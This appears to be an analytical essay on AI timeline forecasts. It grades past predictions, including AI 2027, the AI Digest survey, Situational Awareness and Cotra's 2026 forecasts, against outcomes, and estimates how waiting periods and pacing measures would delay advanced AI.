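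Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, predicted that Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It expected that by early 2027 AI would make research engineering perhaps twice as fast and complete a full day's task more often than not. Anthropic appears to have reached that speedup by spring 2026, if Kwa's estimate of 2.5× is right, and METR's time horizons passed a full day's work at about the same time. Anthropic's forecast may still fail, but there is now less reason to expect it to fail by a wide margin.

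Tom Davidson, who models the effects of automated AI research, thinks full automation will come sooner than he had expected but doubts that an intelligence explosion must follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step.

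The second step is less certain. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from having much effect, but such a shortage could still become severe later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers might not discover them faster than their computing power grows. In that case, progress could slow down even if AI did all the research.

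### How much different milestones explain

Some of these forecasts describe different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to excel at improving AI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers law, accounting and every other mainly non-physical job. Christiano's warning concerns a loss of human control, which could come before or after either milestone.

The difference in milestones explains only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, at least on the AI Futures Project's assumptions. Around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about a year later than his median for the Automated Coder, and Lifland's was about two and a half years later. AGI as they define it is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, adding two or three years gives 2029 or 2030, still about two decades before the panel's dates.

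The choice of milestone can matter much more in other experts' forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human jobs. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is too long to reflect only a difference in difficulty. Many respondents may not have thought the question through, or may have assumed that employers and regulators would be slow to let machines replace workers.

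Timing explains another part of the gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel half a year before METR's report. A new poll would show how far the evidence from Anthropic persuades people outside the small group of forecasters who follow it closely. The rest of the disagreement is mainly about whether AI that automates its own research would soon master everything else.

### What deliberate delay would change

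The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expects one has to add the delay separately. Anthropic gave a first real example on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from those improvements when it starts.

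Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland simulated both measures, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
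|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days for Lifland | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The total delay can be longer than a single waiting period because the rule applies to each new model. It is still modest because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, while they wait. Lifland's estimates for the longer period make the generous assumptions that the rule is in force from January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

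Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, even if none overlapped with other work.

None of these measures would move a forecast from 2027 to 2030. A two-month delay would move a median forecast from September 2027 to November, which is less than the difference between the results of the forecasters' own methods. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about four extra months.

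## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will automate its own research in 2027. But several forecasters also gave dates for earlier milestones, and most of those dates had passed by December 2026.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* is the easiest forecast to check because it contains many numerical predictions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their medians were later, as they clarified in a note that November. The most likely year can come before the median when much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years. Someone who gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029 considers 2027 the most likely year, yet reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. Some of the team had medians in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten.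 The team therefore expected events to happen somewhat later than in their scenario.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which leads the field. Its figures compare with those of the real leaders as follows:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's power capacity, late 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
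| Leading company's computing capacity, late 2025 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Training compute of the best public model, late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, the largest known run) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Yearly spending on data centres, 2025 | $400 billion | over $400 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by the end of October (Anthropic) |

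The SWE-bench score and OpenAI's revenue come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the power capacity from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and the spending from JPMorganChase's *2026 Tech Trends* (2026). The power forecast was almost exactly right, but OpenAI had 0.9 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity per gigawatt instead of the 1.25 million the scenario assumed.

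In the AI 2027 scenario, the coding agents of 2025 take instructions through chat programs and sometimes save their users days of work, but they are unreliable. The AI Futures Project considers this fairly accurate, except that people seldom used agents through chat programs. By early 2026 in the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. This forecast was more cautious than Dario Amodei's, made a month before the scenario was published, that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months.

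The political forecasts did worse. The scenario has China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, pooling the work of rival companies and sending over 80% of new chips to one giant site beside a nuclear power plant. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this had apparently not happened, though they still thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power was reasonable. The scenario puts the best Chinese company six months behind OpenBrain, but the real gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months. The lead among American companies was also smaller than predicted, at most two months instead of three to nine.

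### From a late arrival to a pace

To combine such different results, the forecasters convert each into a pace multiplier by dividing the months the scenario allowed by the months it actually took. For example, a level forecast for month 12 but reached in month 16 gives 0.75. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, and the forecasters put the pace at 0.44.

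In February 2026 they estimated an overall pace of about 65%, from categories that differed widely:

| Measure | Pace in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Revenue | about 1.16 |
| Company valuation | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | 0.17 |

The revenue figure follows from Lifland's statement that revenue and valuation averaged 80%. The time horizon has two scores because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and rose too steeply. Horizons were a third behind schedule compared with that graph, but slightly ahead compared with a typical run of the project's model.

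The overall result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The graders' choice was sensible, since most of their uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. But depending on the method, the same 15 results can show progress more than a third slower than predicted or close to schedule.

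An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which it called a delay of weeks, not months. But a month's delay so soon after publication means that progress ran at only about 0.83 times the predicted pace. No model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of September either, and the best score at the end of the year was only 80.9%.

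By August 2026 the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included. Part of the change came from assessing a different set of predictions. They dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and the compute forecasts for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. They also began to estimate separately how much public and internal models sped up research. Their largest error was now in forecasting public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it.

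They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone around the end of 2026, a few months before its superhuman coder appears in March 2027.

### The low score for research speed

The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the most important score is far below the 65% average. The forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, and on that measure the score was 17%. In its view, the average mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are only loosely related to what AI can do in the real world.

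Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 17% mostly reflects a corrected starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and they thought AI was already helping more than it was. To use invented numbers, they might have expected AI's speed-up of research to rise from 1.2× to 1.5× when it really rose from 1.0× to 1.25×. The speed-up would then be only 0.05 above the assumed start, or 17% of the expected rise of 0.3, even though it had actually risen by 0.25, or 83% of the expected rise.

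In their replies, Kokotajlo accepts 17% as the score but warns against reading it as the speed of progress, while Lifland writes that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 0.83 times the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's account fits better with the project's later statement that uplift was far behind the other measures.

The AI Futures Project commented that the grade was arguably too harsh, and as a measure of speed it is. But a lower starting point also means that AI contributed less to research throughout 2025, so the scenario was behind schedule in a way that matters for its dates, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August. A more basic problem is that nobody observed either number, so the grade is based on comparing an old guess with a newer one.

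### Five months ahead

In November, the acceleration attributed to AI went from being the measure furthest behind the scenario to the one furthest ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7× acceleration they attribute to AI, based on METR's work at Anthropic, is five months ahead of the scenario.

The scenario's text allows a rough check. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that better algorithms supply about half of AI progress and more computing power the other half. If AI makes algorithms improve *m* times as fast, the overall pace is

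(1 + *m*) ÷ 2.

An overall pace of 1.7 therefore requires *m* = 2.4. OpenBrain's *m* is 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of 2026, between 2 and 3 in January 2027, and 4 in March 2027. On this reading, Anthropic was two or three months ahead of OpenBrain in November, rather than five.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects the result more than the choice of method does. If AI gets 80% of the credit, METR's range of 1.3× to 3× corresponds to *m* = 1.5 to 4.2, so Anthropic could be anywhere from about nine months behind the scenario to nearly five months ahead of it.

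A measure can go from last to first so quickly because it grows exponentially from almost nothing. If AI's contribution doubles every 3.5 months, a 12% speed-up in February becomes about 70% by November. The measures are also more closely linked in the scenario than in reality. OpenBrain needs very large training runs to produce a model that is good at research, whereas real companies got useful coding agents from smaller runs with more reinforcement learning. Training compute could therefore lag while research sped up. Valuations depend on investors' expectations as well as sales, and by spring 2026 they had caught up with the scenario without a matching jump in AI capabilities.

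### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. This survey is a broader test of forecasting than a single scenario, which can be right by luck. Most respondents who worked in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

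Five questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research: machine learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking contests (Cybench), ordinary computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics (FrontierMath). Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of intervals containing the outcome |
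|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

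The second starting values for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are the scores of OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. The announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, so the respondents' overall confidence was about right. They were overconfident mainly about revenue. The starting figure they received was partly out of date, and the three companies' actual revenue was about $6.4 billion. Even with that figure, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

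The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with little training.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark gains than those who expected them later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so a year of benchmark scores gave little reason to prefer either group's dates.

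### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that it was quite plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner expected growth in training compute and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude per year. Epoch AI estimates 0.7 for compute (5× a year) and just under 0.5 for algorithms (3× a year), so he was right about algorithms and slightly low on compute. Investment exceeded his projections, and reviewers who revisited the essay in 2026 consider this his clearest success.

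He predicted that revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March this looked like his clearest failure, because the most generous estimate was $60 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached $100 billion by about August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). By the end of October their total was roughly $130 billion. He was wrong by a month or two at most if he meant the whole industry. No single company had reached $100 billion yet, though Anthropic was at $81 billion, so the forecast had not come true if he meant one company. The March judgment was premature because sales were doubling every few months, and at the pace Anthropic kept up during most of 2026, a 40% shortfall takes less than three months to close.

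He wrongly predicted that open models would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026 the best open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were perhaps three to six months behind the frontier and much cheaper. A narrower version of the claim holds, because the best models are still closed and their lead grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. In the Arena's ratings that month, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and DeepSeek's had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time.

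The essay's prediction of a formal government AI project by 2027 or 2028 is still open, as is its main claim about AI researchers.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of software tasks that AI agents would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best agent measured at the time could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up.

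Cotra revised the forecast within weeks, after METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The correction, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), relies less on that uncertain number than on results for individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 32 even if it doubled only every seven months. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, which would require a doubling every 3.3 months.

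The later evidence falls between the two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours in September, already at the upper end of Cotra's original range. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would be around 85 hours at the end of December.

Cotra had made ten other predictions for 2026, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August:

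| Field | Easier task (80% chance by December) | Harder task (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | solve the hardest olympiad problem: done | write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Designing games | make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an equally impressive visual novel: not done |
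| Video | make a coherent four-minute film: close | make one of festival quality: not done |
| Organising events | plan a child's birthday party: unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The differences between tasks matter more than this average. Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, was furthest ahead. Planning a wedding means dealing with dozens of people over several months, and no program can check the result.

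Ryan Greenblatt made a related mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had expected horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but the real factor seemed to be around 20. The year before, he had erred in the other direction by thinking unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When he did not see it, he considered it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If Naam's conversion from ECI scores is right, the 80% horizon was about 27 hours in September 2026, and at the recent pace it would reach a working month in mid-2027.

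### Models that the public can't use

Most of these comparisons date progress by public releases, which works only if companies release their best models promptly. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would stop doing so. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds its newest model, Agent-2, in January 2027, partly because the model is dangerous and partly to use it for research. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the public's understanding of AI to fall further and further behind the most advanced models as a result.

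Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, nine months earlier than the scenario predicted such a step. Two months later, the public got Claude Fable 5, which seems to have been similarly capable. In two months, the leading models gain a little over two ECI points, and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by almost half. Anyone judging the frontier only by public models in May would have underestimated it by that much.

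A constant delay between finishing and releasing models does little harm to a forecast, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose companies release models one month after finishing them at the start of a year and three months after at the end. The public then sees ten months of progress in twelve, and measures a pace one sixth too low. When companies release a backlog of finished models, progress suddenly looks faster than it is.

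The distortion also affects comparisons between countries. Lifland and colleagues point out that if Chinese companies were four months behind, one of them should have had a model as good as Mythos Preview by August, and they doubt that any did. The gap between countries' public models can therefore understate the gap between their best models.

METR avoided part of the problem at Anthropic by dating unreleased models from when most staff could use them. Outsiders can't make this correction for other companies because those companies don't publish such dates. One reader commenting on the February grading guessed that the companies' own staff were getting the best coding agents only about a month before customers. If so, the delay had at least doubled by the time of Mythos Preview.

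### Errors by type of quantity

A forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points is hard to compare with one that is wrong by $14 billion. Converting the errors into time makes it easier:

| Forecast | Predicted date | Approximate real date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company has 2.5 million H100-equivalents (*AI 2027*) | end of 2025 | spring 2026 | 3 months late |
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP (*AI 2027*) | late 2025 | April 2026, if Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview is right | 4–5 months late |
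| Three companies' revenue reaches $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | end of 2025 | summer 2025 | 5 months early |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion (*AI 2027*) | 2026 | June 2026 | up to 6 months early |
| Time horizon reaches 24 hours (Cotra) | end of 2026 | June 2026 | 6 months early |
| China begins to merge its AI projects (*AI 2027*) | mid-2026 | not by August 2026 | unknown |

The real dates for computing capacity, revenue and the time horizon are estimated by assuming steady growth between measurements, so they could be wrong by a month or two.

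Forecasts of inputs were the most accurate, though they tended to be too early. Companies order chips and start buildings years ahead, so forecasters can see much of the next year's supply, and the usual surprise is a construction delay. Much older long-range models by Cotra and Tom Davidson also came close on spending and the price of computation, according to a review by Scott Alexander quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

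Those models underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. They assumed 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the actual rate a 243-fold gain, so a forecast can get the inputs right and still be far wrong about what they produce. Cotra's number came mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task.

One-year benchmark forecasts were good on average, with errors in both directions. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench, where scores were already high, and underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some didn't extend the existing trend. Revenue forecasts were mostly too low, even from people who expected very fast progress. Many forecasters projected that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year, but it grew faster.

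Forecasts of the speed of work are the hardest to judge, because people still disagree about the current speed. A forecast can predict the growth correctly and get the level wrong, as *AI 2027* did by its own account.

Politics and public opinion changed later than forecasters predicted. Forecasters who follow AI closely expected other people to react as they would. The AI Digest respondents predicted that the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem would rise more than fourfold, but it rose by less than 50%. Governments can also act suddenly after years of inaction, so trends are of little help in predicting when they will act.

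### Who does the grading

The most detailed scores come from forecasters assessing their own predictions. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, chose which of its predictions to score, estimated several of the outcomes and then used the result as evidence for its next forecast. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the AI Digest survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded. Cotra scored the ten predictions for 2026 with a lot of help from Fable and Sol, two AI models made by companies whose progress was under review.

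The grades still look honest, because the AI Futures Project published its spreadsheet and the less favourable ways of averaging, and Cotra leaned towards the stricter model when the two models disagreed about the birthday party. But a grader makes many small decisions after seeing the results. When public attention turned out to be the project's largest error, its authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. One suggested that they should perhaps have left the category out, since public awareness doesn't make AI develop faster. The argument is reasonable, but nobody made it before the prediction failed. A reader of the August post objected that the authors' sense of rising interest came from a biased sample, because they mostly meet people who care about AI.

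Concrete predictions are also easier to score than vague ones, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Cotra notes this bias in the ten predictions. It makes progress look faster than it would on work that is hard to specify.

Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast 2025 and 2026 largely by extending past trends in a straight line. Their most important predictions begin in 2027, when they assume that AI speeds up its own development, and they thought events that year could go up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. *Second Thoughts* argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a long, complicated transition will not disagree much about events until very powerful AI exists, so accurate forecasts up to then support neither view. Lifland replies that evidence will appear earlier for those who look for it carefully. METR's estimate for Anthropic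 is the first substantial evidence of this kind, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted an acceleration caused by AI at roughly this time, and extending the earlier trend would not have predicted one.
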